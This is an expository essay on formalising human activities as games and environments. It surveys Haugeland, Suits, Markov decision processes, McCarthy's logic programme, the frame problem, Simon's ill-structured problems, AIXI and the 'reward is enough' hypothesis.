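# Formalising human activity as games and environments, and what game-playing agents show

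## What it means to put an activity into a formal environment

Formalising a human activity means describing it so exactly that a machine could work out, from the description alone, which situations can arise, what a person may do in each of them and how well the person has done. Computer scientists call such a description an environment. The rule books of board games already specify all three, and programs that learn inside such environments now play chess and Go better than any human. Most human activities have no such rule book. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone could write one for running a business, bringing up a child or holding a conversation, and about how far the success of game-playing programs is relevant to that question.

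John Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the philosophy of artificial intelligence, traced the ambition to formalise reasoning to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning "is but reckoning". The reasoning at issue here is practical reasoning, which is about what to do rather than what is true. Much of it runs from ends to means. *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016), a survey for logicians, repeats an example from Aristotle. A doctor wants to heal a man. He believes that balancing the man's humours will heal him, that heat will balance the humours and that rubbing will produce heat, so he rubs him. Healing is the end and the other steps are means. Health may in turn serve a further purpose, such as getting back to work, but on the usual view the chain stops at things a person pursues for their own sake, which philosophers call final ends.

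### Games with exact rules

Haugeland's account of a formal system describes the easiest case. A formal system is like a game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. Specifying the tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed in each position is enough to define one. Many also have a goal position. His example is peg solitaire, which starts with thirty-two pegs on a board of thirty-three holes, with the centre hole empty. The only move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the peg that was jumped. The goal is to finish with a single peg in the centre.

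Haugeland identified three properties of this game. It is self-contained, so the weather, the economy and even a fire in the building make no difference to the position. It is perfectly definite, because a peg is either in a hole or not. The Open University's *Formal systems*, a course page that explains the same account through chess, gives the example of a knight near the edge of its square, which still counts as fully on that square. The game is also finitely checkable, meaning that a player can determine whether a move is legal in a finite number of checks. A formal game, then, is an activity whose positions, permitted moves and winning condition are fixed and can be checked exactly.

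A formal game does not depend on what its pieces are made of. Haugeland described a game in which the player shifts lettered and numbered dominoes between two baskets, and showed that it is equivalent to peg solitaire because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. For the same reason, a computer with no board can play real chess. Any claim to have formalised an activity can be judged by whether the description has a position for every situation that matters and a move for every act that matters.

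School algebra meets the standard, with formulae as tokens and permitted transformations as moves, even though it isn't played for fun. Haugeland thought that politics and courtship, though sometimes called games, do not meet it because "just about anything could be relevant" to them. They fail more because they are not self-contained than because they are vague. He also distinguished the problem of specifying which moves are legal from the problem of choosing among them, which he called control. A complete set of rules for an activity would not solve the control problem.

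### Why anyone accepts the rules

Bernard Suits's *The Elements of Sport* (1973) defines playing a game in a way that explains what a player is doing, which exact rules do not. It summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A player tries to bring about a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits called this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, game. The player uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. The player accepts those rules just because accepting them makes the activity possible, which Suits called the lusory attitude.

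He illustrated the last element with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and learns that a rule forbids going through B, although B is safe and on the quickest route. He grumbles and tries to get the rule revoked. Jones is making the same journey under the same rule, but wants the rule kept. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there before Robinson without passing through B. An observer who saw only their movements could not tell that Jones was in a race and Smith was just on a journey.

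A runner, Suits noted, may have three purposes at once: to cross the line ahead of the others, to win (which requires crossing it first by fair means) and to take part in a race. He placed the last of these outside the game, among the goals people have in life, like wealth or glory. A scoreboard records winning but not the wish to take part. An earlier paper, *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967), described a related difficulty. Suits wanted to contrast play with work, which he defined as the search for the most efficient available means to a goal, but found that a poker player also looks for such means once the rules are given. Play differs from work in the reason for accepting the rules, and a formal description of poker can list every rule without giving that reason.

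A writer in the New Statesman (2019) pointed out that Suits's definition includes mountain climbing, which few people call a game, and excludes Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which is one. *On the Concept of a Game* argues that his conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Little in the rest of this report depends on the everyday meaning of "game". It matters more that Suits and Haugeland were describing different things, which happen to coincide in chess. Algebra fits only Haugeland's description because it is formal but isn't play, and golf fits only Suits's because the wind affects the result, so the game isn't self-contained.

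Suits also doubted that skill at games carries over to anything else. He wrote that a golf swing is useless in any other pursuit, and that chess has about as much in common with military strategy as golf has with chopping wood. He gave no evidence for this and was thinking of human players, but the same doubt applies to machines that master games.

### States, actions, rewards and histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards for what it does. Its standard way of writing down an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines, in the usual way, as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, or possible situations. A is the set of actions. P gives, for each state and action, the probability of each state that might come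 next. R gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At every step the agent receives the current state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that assigns actions (or probabilities over actions) to states. The environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

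G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount keeps this sum finite when the interaction has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earlier rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview, Murphy (2025) calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only the next reward.

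Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier past. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest state and action. Whoever writes the description must therefore include in the state any part of the past that still matters. In chess, for example, the positions of the pieces do not show whether the king has already moved, which affects the right to castle, so the state must also record this. Using Markov states and rewards does not commit anyone to the reward hypothesis, the much stronger claim that every goal can be expressed as cumulative reward.

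Agents in the world rarely see the whole state. Murphy's example is a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. The partially observed version of the MDP therefore adds a hidden state and a rule for what the agent observes of it. The agent must then rely on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. If it knows how the world works, it can summarise that history as a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. In principle, the belief state is all it needs to act as well as possible, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable" in practice.

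Histories also offer a way round the Markov assumption. Murphy points out that the assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. No state then ever recurs. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, accepts this and works with a "history process", in which an agent cannot reset the environment or return to an earlier history. This resembles a career more than a game of chess, which players can start again from the same position. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) goes further, arguing that four foundations of the field conflict with the aim of building agents that never stop learning, and that each supports the others: the MDP, the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards, and testing agents in episodes that start afresh.

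With histories allowed, the formalism is general enough to fit almost any activity. But an agent learns nothing from a tuple whose elements are unspecified, and the dispute is about whether anyone can specify them.

### A trip to the airport

Take a traveller who has a flight to catch. Thomason describes the trip to the airport as a planning problem: the traveller has a stock of actions, knows what each requires and what it brings about, knows the starting situation, and looks for a sequence of actions that ends at the airport. With prices and chances added it becomes a small decision problem. Suppose that catching the flight is worth 200 and missing it is worth nothing. A taxi costs 40 and arrives in time with probability 0.9; a train costs 10 and arrives in time with probability 0.8. The expected values are

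taxi: 0.9 × 200 − 40 = 140

train: 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

and the traveller should take the train. As an MDP the problem has three states (at home, at the airport in time, at the airport too late), two actions, four transition probabilities and a reward equal to the worth of the result minus the fare. With only one decision to make, the discount can stay at 1.

Setting up this problem was harder than doing the arithmetic. Someone had to choose the options, and left out getting a lift from a neighbour, taking a later flight and making a phone call that would make the trip unnecessary. They also had to define the outcomes, and their definition treats a traveller who misses the plane and walks onto the next one the same as a traveller who misses a funeral. Finally, they had to get the probabilities from somewhere, and a small change in these can affect which option is better. If the train's chance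 is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the two options tie at 140.

The calculation also values the flight at 200, on the same scale as the fares, and the answer depends on that figure. For a flight worth V, the taxi is better whenever 0.9V − 40 exceeds 0.8V − 10, which means whenever V is above 300. A traveller who cannot say whether the trip is worth 200 or 400 therefore cannot use the calculation to choose. Perhaps he could find out by reflecting on what the trip is for, but that reflection is also practical reasoning, and it is not part of the calculation.

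### From the menu to the wrath of Achilles

Thomason complains that most discussions of practical reasoning "cover only a very small part of the territory", and sets out sixteen cases to show how wide it is. A diner quickly settles on a good enough meal from a menu and wine list that allow more than 400,000 combinations. A chess player faces some 10⁴³ possible continuations. An architect designs a house by balancing constraints and competing wishes and borrowing from earlier designs, and may have to revise the plan when building starts. Someone typing an email at perhaps seventy words a minute decides what to say, how to word it and where to put their fingers. A speaker in conversation may need to be interesting, discreet, helpful and polite in the same sentence. Achilles, insulted by Agamemnon, considers drawing his sword and killing the king, but holds back. In Homer's telling, the goddess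 Athena seizes him by the hair, but Thomason treats her as a literary device and reads the scene as reasoning that checks an impulse.

He then lists sixteen features on which such cases differ. They include how many variables matter, whether preferences conflict, how much time there is, whether the senses and muscles are involved, whether others are on the team, how great the risk is, whether emotion affects the choice and whether the person is already committed to a plan. The feature that matters most for formalisation is whether the context supplies "a definite, relatively small set of actions" or leaves the set open-ended. It is perhaps more important that the set be definite than that it be small, since the diner and the chess player have enormous numbers of options, all generated by the menu and the rules. No comparable menu or set of rules generates the things a person might next say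 to a friend, or the houses they might draw.

The actions in typing an email are as definite as those in chess, because an email is a string of characters and a keyboard has a fixed number of keys. But a list of keystrokes does not distinguish an apology from a refusal, so whoever describes the activity at that level has to put everything that matters about the message into the measure of success.

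Success can be hard to measure even when the actions are clear. Thomason's factory scheduler assigns known operations to known machines, but it is supposed to meet order dates, limit work in process, make full use of resources and avoid disruption on the shop floor. Thomason doubts that any single, coherent utility function (one number for how good each result is) can reconcile these four goals, because sales staff and production managers weigh them differently. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, a shorter version of the survey, Thomason (2011) adds that people deliberate about what is better than what, so preferences can be a result of practical reasoning as well as an input to it. Achilles, for example, can easily list his two options but has to work out which is better.

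None of this shows that some activities cannot be formalised. Thomason thinks that many of the differences are matters of degree, and takes this as a reason to look for one general account. He grants that chess and textbook decision problems such as Savage's omelet have been useful to study, but warns that a theory built only on such cases may contribute little to a more general one. In both kinds of problem, someone has already isolated and quantified the relevant factors, as with the figures for the airport.

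There are five competing views on whether the same can be done for open-ended activity. Some logicians hold that practical reasoning can be written as logic, if the logic goes well beyond ordinary deduction. Many reinforcement learning researchers hold that any purpose can be posed as reward in a suitable environment. But some philosophers argue that skilled people respond to situations directly, without applying rules, so no set of rules captures what they know. Others argue that people often begin with goals too vague to score, such as a good holiday or a decent life, and work out what those goals consist of as they pursue them. Some decision theorists argue that nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, because some have not yet occurred to anyone.

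## The view that practical reasoning can be written as logic

The proposal that a machine could decide what to do by logical deduction dates from December 1958, when John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, presented *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) at a conference in Teddington, England. He described a program, the advice taker, that would store information as sentences in a formal language and deduce further sentences from them. Some of these would be imperatives, and the program would carry out any imperative it deduced. A person could teach the program something just by adding a sentence.

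According to Thomason's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy used logic because he thought nobody could build a solution to a reasoning problem without understanding the problem, and writing it out as logic is a way to understand it. This case for the programme does not depend on machines working by deduction. Thomason adds that many researchers would rather have a machine learn the behaviour, even if no one could then follow its reasoning.

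### The airport trip as a deduction

McCarthy's example was the trip to the airport. The traveller is at his desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. In the formal language these facts become at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and so on. Other sentences say that a person can walk between places at home and, with a car, drive between places in the county. One sentence gives the goal, want(at(I, airport)). A general rule connects wanting with doing: if someone wants a result and a sequence of actions would achieve it, he is to do the first action in the sequence. The program deduces

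do(go(desk, car, walking))

and the traveller walks to his car.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the exchange that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He pointed out that if "at" means "near", it cannot be transitive, or everything would be near everything else. He also denied that the conclusion followed in any serious sense, because the traveller might do better to call a taxi or cancel the flight, and the argument ignored the time, the distance and the speed of the car. Above all, he could not see how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that a given deduction needs. Hubert Dreyfus later used this doubt about relevance to criticise the whole programme.

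McCarthy replied that "at" stood for the relation between a place and a larger place containing it, and that he had offered the example to study kinds of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. He had deliberately left out convenient premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because there would be one for every pair of places in the county, about half a million for a thousand places, and people do not carry that many in their heads. He intended the logic to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small one and that solving them there would make the rest easy.

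The deduction is valid, because the rule that connects wanting with doing is one of its premises. But that rule is not always true, because people often want something, have a way of getting it and sensibly do something else. Bar-Hillel's taxi example is therefore an objection to that premise, and a better logic would not answer it.

### Why the means do not follow from the end

Without such a rule, the reasoning is not valid at all. The philosopher Anthony Kenny showed this in 1966 with Aristotle's doctor, who rubs a man in order to heal him. As Thomason sets it out, with P for the man's being healed, Q for his humours being balanced, R for his being heated and S for his being rubbed, the argument runs

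P; if Q then P; if R then Q; if S then R; therefore S.

Suppose the man warmed himself by the fire and recovered, and nobody rubbed him. All four premises are then true and the conclusion is false. Deduction would go from the rubbing to the cure, whereas the doctor reasons from the cure he wants back to the rubbing. The first premise is also a problem, since the doctor believes only that the man is to be healed, not that he is healed.

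The logician Georg Henrik von Wright repaired the argument by strengthening the premises so that each step is necessary for the next. The man will not get warm unless the doctor rubs him, his humours will not balance unless he gets warm, and so on. It then follows that the doctor must rub him. Thomason objects that such premises are rarely true. There are other ways to warm a patient, and choosing among means is a large part of this kind of reasoning.

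In another of Kenny's examples, someone has to be in London at 4.15, knows the 2.30 train will get him there, and decides to catch it. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, list three ways to accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get to London, catching the train may rule out something more worthwhile, or it may have a side effect bad enough to justify giving up the goal. They therefore treat the argument as giving only a presumption in favour of the train, which stands until someone asks a question that has no satisfactory answer. They list sixteen questions that can be used to challenge arguments of this kind.

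Some of the questions concern how the traveller describes his goal. In their version, he wants to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving London for Australia. If the goal is to be in London by half past four, the alternative to the train is to drive. If it is to see the friend, he could go straight to Heathrow. If it is to do what friendship requires, a phone call and an apology may be enough. A formal description that records only the first goal leaves out the last two options, and correct deduction from that description cannot recover them.

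Researchers on automated planning avoided the invalid step by using logic only to derive the results of actions. Their axioms entail that if the doctor rubs the man, the man will be healed in the resulting situation, but not that the doctor rubs him. A separate search then looks for a sequence of actions whose result meets the goal. Thomason thinks this effectively solved the problem that philosophers had stalled on in the 1960s and 1970s.

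### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

The language for such axioms came from McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. In their situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one completely, so the axioms state only particular facts about it. A property that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether a safe is open, is a fluent. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in situation s. For a person called Ann, opening a safe with a key then looks like this:

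has(Ann, Key, s) ∧ fits(Key, Safe) ∧ at(Ann, Safe, s) → open(Safe, result(Ann, opens(Safe, Key), s))

If Ann has the key, the key fits the safe, and she is at the safe, then the safe is open after she opens it with the key. The same holds for any other person, key and safe. To open a combination safe, a person has to know the combination, so McCarthy and Hayes added a term for the person's idea of it. They could then prove that the person can open the safe only if that idea is correct.

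McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because they had no premise that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend is still at home. They could add these premises, but a longer plan would need many more. With n actions and m fluents (conditions that can change over time), they might need as many as mn statements that a certain action does not change a certain fluent, which is 20,000 for 100 actions and 200 fluents. They called this the frame problem, and *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes it as the obstacle that early attempts to formalise planning soon met.

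Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at Toronto, published a much shorter way of writing these axioms in 1991. Instead of taking each action and listing what it leaves alone, he took each fluent and listed everything that can change it. For the safe, simplified, his successor-state axiom would be:

a safe is open after action a if and only if a opens it, or it was open before and a does not close it.

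This one sentence covers all the actions unrelated to safes. A domain with 200 fluents and 100 actions needs 200 such sentences, plus 100 that specify when each action is possible, so about 300 axioms replace up to 20,000. The logic is ordinary deduction, with the added assumption that actions with different names are different actions.

The method works only if each list of actions is complete. Drilling through the door also opens the safe, but if drilling is not on the list, the axiom implies that the safe stays shut. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper who puts $20 in his wallet can assume that it will still be there when he reaches the shop, but he cannot assume this if he leaves it on the counter while he looks around, because a stranger might take it. Reiter's axioms solve the problem of length, and they suit activities for which somebody can list the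 actions beforehand.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Even a complete list of actions does not specify when each action succeeds. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways the phone call might fail: the page may be missing from the directory, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the company may have printed it wrongly, the friend may have got his phone too recently to be listed correctly, the phone system may be out of order, or the friend may fall ill. An axiom could exclude all seven, but someone could always think of more, a difficulty called the qualification problem. Shorter axioms do not solve it, because nobody has written down the missing conditions.

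McCarthy and Hayes rejected the remedy of attaching a probability to every statement because people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers. They suggested an operator meaning "normally" instead. For example, if dialling the number normally leads to a conversation, the program may conclude that it probably will, unless it has a sentence to the contrary. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

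Ordinary logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, which means that anything that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. In a nonmonotonic logic, new information can remove a conclusion. Three papers published in 1980, by McCarthy, by Reiter, and by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, developed such logics in different ways. In Reiter's version, the basic rule is to conclude C from A if nothing implies not-C. The program concludes that the caller will get through because he has dialled the number. If new information then shows that the system is out of order, the program withdraws the conclusion, although none of its premises has turned out to be false. Philosophers call the new information a defeater, and Elijah Millgram has stressed how difficult it is to foresee defeaters in practical reasoning.

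Such rules are common in practice. For example, if an airline database lists no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, a program using it concludes that there isn't one. The drawback is that the same premises can support several sets of conclusions, each consistent in itself. This happens because whether a rule applies depends on what the program cannot conclude, which depends on which other rules it has applied.

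In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, showed how serious this was. In their example, Fred is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at him. The axioms include the rule that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. By default, every fact persists through every action unless there is reason to think otherwise. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. This makes one exception to the default, because Fred does not stay alive through the shot. But a reasoner could just as well start by assuming that Fred stays alive. The gun must then have become unloaded during the wait, which is also only one exception. The logic permits both outcomes, and a program that accepts only what holds in both cannot conclude that Fred is dead.

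The Yale shooting problem showed that a logic in which conclusions can be withdrawn still needs a way to decide which expectation to give up. People have no difficulty with this case because they know that waiting does not unload guns. Later systems put that causal knowledge into the formalism. Reiter's successor-state axioms do so directly, because the axiom for "loaded" lists the actions that unload a gun, and waiting is not one of them. Thomason reports that no single theory has won, but that the surviving ones give intuitively correct results over a wide range of test cases.

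### Cracking an egg

Researchers wrote most of those test cases themselves and kept them small. The computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed a harder one, which was to explain how a cook cracks a raw egg on the edge of a bowl so that the contents end up inside. He also asked what happens if the cook brings the egg down very slowly, if the bowl is made of paper or stands upside down, or if the egg is hard-boiled.

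Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published axioms for the standard case of the problem, in which a blow cracks the shell, the cook opens it over the bowl, and the contents fall in and stay there. Even this case required general knowledge about containers, liquids and materials. The axioms did not cover every variant, and a new one could always require knowledge that nobody had included. They also left out the movements of the hand. As Thomason notes, people solve this problem by acting, mostly without conscious thought, so a full account would have to connect the reasoning to the senses and muscles.

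### Rules and weights in a legal dispute

Law looks more promising than cookery, since it already has written rules with stated exceptions. Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, examined one of the best attempts, Henry Prakken's formalisation of a Dutch dispute about a tent. The Nieborgs, a couple, could not afford to buy van der Velde's tent, but he let them use it, and they did work around his house. Nieborg later claimed that the work had paid for the tent. Van der Velde took it back by force and sold it to someone else.

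Dutch law presumes that a person who possesses a thing in good faith owns it, unless someone else owned it less than three years earlier and lost it involuntarily. Prakken wrote the presumption and the exception as default rules and gave the exception priority. He also represented the order of the argument, including which statement answered which and who had to prove what. Franklin considers this part a success.

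The outcome depended on whether van der Velde had sold the tent or lent it. Two other witnesses said Nieborg had spoken of it with gratitude, which suggested a loan. Nieborg answered that he had done far too much work for a mere thank-you. Prakken's system records that the gratitude supports one side and the amount of work the other, but not how strongly. The judge decided that it was a loan after considering the testimony "jointly", and Prakken commented that the judge's reasoning seemed flawed or at least incomplete. Franklin replies that it was incomplete because it relied on applying a sense of how people behave to matters of degree. He concludes that formal methods can represent the structure of a legal argument but that, on the evidence of 2012, AI methods could not weigh its strength.

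Franklin thinks that evidence should be weighed using probability rather than default rules. Yet he finds it ridiculous to equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with 0.937 or any other exact figure, and asks who would supply the numbers. McCarthy and Hayes made a similar objection in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a role for defaults in planning, where it can make sense to ignore even a fairly likely event if the planner can do nothing useful about it. The two positions are compatible, since a planner, unlike a judge, often does not have to decide how likely something is.

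### What the logic still lacks

Thomason concludes that no adequate logic of practical reasoning exists, but that the materials for one are now available. He divides the task by what a person may have to infer: goals, plans, preferences, intentions, what to do at this moment, and adjustments to an activity already under way. Work on planning is the most advanced. For preferences, he sketches the case of a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear. She expects rain, knows that she will stay wet unless she goes home, and wants neither to stay wet nor to go home. Logic can bring out the conflict, but she could still conclude in favour of either going home or walking on. He knows of no useful work on how a person picks a task in a free moment.

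Thomason says least about how a planning problem is set up. Every planning problem in this literature begins with a list of actions and fluents that someone has already selected, and Thomason writes that the goal must "somehow" suggest which ones are relevant. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is likewise no known systematic account of how to choose the fluents. Bar-Hillel raised this question in 1958, and the progress on frames and defaults has not answered it. Thomason's optimism is well supported for reasoning that starts from a given list, but not yet for open-ended activity, where making the list is much of the work.

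Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can now do much of what the programme was supposed to make possible. In 2026 they can usually explain why a paper bowl is a poor choice for cracking eggs, or suggest an eighth reason why a phone call might fail, without being given axioms about eggs or telephones. They can do the elementary verbal reasoning that McCarthy found missing from the programs of his day. Franklin's second conclusion is also out of date as a claim about AI, since a model will weigh the witnesses in the tent case if asked, though it may not do so well.

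Language models have not settled whether practical reasoning can be written as logic. McCarthy and Hayes had already considered that a machine might become intelligent through simulated evolution without its designers understanding how, but they preferred to state the knowledge explicitly. They also granted that a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by exact rules, could in principle represent anything a person does. They thought this description was of little use because the facts a person knows do not correspond to anything one could easily write into a table of states. A language model is formal in the same weak sense. It computes its answers by exact arithmetic, but its billions of numbers do not include a premise about when phone calls fail or a rule for when to take the taxi.

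## The view that any purpose can be posed as reward in an environment

The logicians did not explain who draws up the list of actions and facts that a planner starts from. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell pioneered the study of problem solving by computer, answered that the problem solver draws it up while working. Many reinforcement learning researchers go further and hold that an agent needs only a way of acting, a way of observing and a number to maximise, and that any human purpose can be expressed as such a number.

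### Problems that take shape during the work

Newell and Simon described problem solving as a search through a problem space, which consists of the states a solver might consider and the operators that turn one state into another. Their program, the General Problem Solver, needed a description of the goal and a table of which operators reduce which differences between the current state and the goal. For the traveller with a flight to catch, the difference between home and the airport is distance, and driving reduces it. Driving requires being at the car, so the program would first solve the smaller problem of getting to the car, by walking.

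A program like this seems to need a well-structured problem. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six requirements that people had set for such problems. A machine must be able to apply a definite test to any proposed solution. The problem space must represent every state the solver might consider, every move, and any knowledge the solver might acquire along the way. If the problem involves acting in the world, the space must reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Finally, all of this must take only a practical amount of computation.

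Simon argued that chess does not meet these requirements for a real player, although it seems to. Every position has a best move in principle, but the player cannot compute it and relies on a rough estimate of how good each position is. The move with the best estimate may still lose. The opponent's reply is often unexpected, and because neither side can take a move back, the player has to work out what the problem has become. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. Chess programs were weak in 1973 and are now far better than any human, but in most positions they still rely on estimates.

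His main example was an architect designing a house. At first there is no definite test of a good design, and no list of options could be complete, since it would have to include domes, A-frames, camel hides and ice. But the architect doesn't need one. The word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind a roof and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind heating. By then the architect has a well-structured problem, which is to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate. One process solves the current small problem, while another recognises features of it and retrieves new requirements and options from memory, reference books or specialists.

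Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. The Sea Lords set the general features, and each department then worked on its own part, such as guns, engines or signalling. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Their requirements often conflicted, and they met to agree on compromises. An architect working alone has no such meetings and may violate an early requirement without noticing.

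Simon called the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization", and saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems needed new kinds of mechanism. He thought existing programs mainly lacked a very large memory from which they could retrieve relevant information. Language models now have something like this. He also considered the objection that the real problem solving happens when someone gives the problem its structure. He and Newell replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem at all. This is a good reply for puzzles of one type, but it is weaker for a business or a family, where later tasks may not resemble earlier ones.

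Simon's example of the architect shows how someone can act sensibly without a complete list of options. But it does not show that the requirements the architect ends up with are the right ones, and Simon did not claim that they would combine into the single measure of success that reinforcement learning requires.

### All computable environments

In the most general version of the formalism, the environment is any rule that determines, perhaps with some randomness, which observation and reward the agent receives after each possible history. This version does not require a list of states.

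Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, used this set-up to define an ideal agent called AIXI, which he described at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is not told which environment it is in, so it considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its actions. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI calculates the reward each possible plan would earn under each program, then uses the weights to average the results for each plan. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

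In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent's policy and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a fixed reference computer. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one in a million. A high score therefore requires doing well in many different environments, and simple ones count most.

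Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The weights also depend on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) call such frameworks "theoretical but incomputable" and prefer to study an agent with limited memory and time in a particular environment.

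The set E matters more to this dispute than the weights do. If the world responds to a person's actions by some computable rule, E contains an environment for running a business, including its customers and competitors. It also contains environments for bringing up a child, but too many of them. Two can have exactly the same events and differ only in the parent's reward, which is the child's exam marks in one and how often the child telephones at the age of thirty in the other. The formalism gives no reason to choose either. It also places the agent outside the environment, although people are part of the world they act in.

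### From one reward to many abilities

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. He claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his wording and connects it with McCarthy's 1998 definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what people's preferences are like, and mathematicians have since worked out conditions under which it holds.

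In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed that intelligence and everything that goes with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This hypothesis is about abilities, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. They proposed that an agent pursuing one simple reward would develop these abilities if its environment was rich enough. They accepted as obvious that one could instead reward an agent separately for each ability, for instance by giving it a point for every object it identifies.

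The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. Nuts vary in size and quality and lie under leaves or snow, the weather changes, and other animals steal them. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places. Misleading thieves about where the nuts are also helps. A squirrel that could not do one of these things would go hungry more often, so the behaviour that best prevents hunger involves perception, motor skill, planning, memory and social intelligence, although the reward specifies none of them.

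Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward makes little difference. An agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and start a pebble-collecting company. Their evidence from working systems includes AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They acknowledge that the environments in such examples are far narrower than those animals face.

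If nearly any reward would produce intelligence, however, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its reward expresses a purpose anyone has. The head of the pebble company might be brilliant, but few people share the goal of collecting so many pebbles. So the claim in *Reward is enough* could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false. Someone who wants to formalise a teacher's work would still have to specify what good teaching is.

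### Whether the abilities would appear

The squirrel argument makes it plausible that the behaviour with the highest reward involves memory and bluffing, but it does not follow that a learner would find that behaviour. A mechanical nut harvester would also reduce a squirrel's hunger, but squirrels do not build them. Silver and colleagues use this example to argue that a machine could not learn to build a harvester from recordings of squirrels. The example also shows that an environment can offer a reward for an ability that the agent never acquires. Which abilities an agent acquires depends on the size of its brain, how it learns and what it already knows.

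Time can be an obstacle even for an agent with enough capacity. Suppose a reward comes only after twenty correct choices in a row, with ten options each time and no sign of progress on the way. An agent that guesses succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. At a million attempts a second, that would take about three million years. Real environments usually give more feedback. Agents can also learn to predict later rewards from early signs, build a model of their surroundings or watch others who already have the skill. Any of these may shorten the search enormously, but how much depends on the case.

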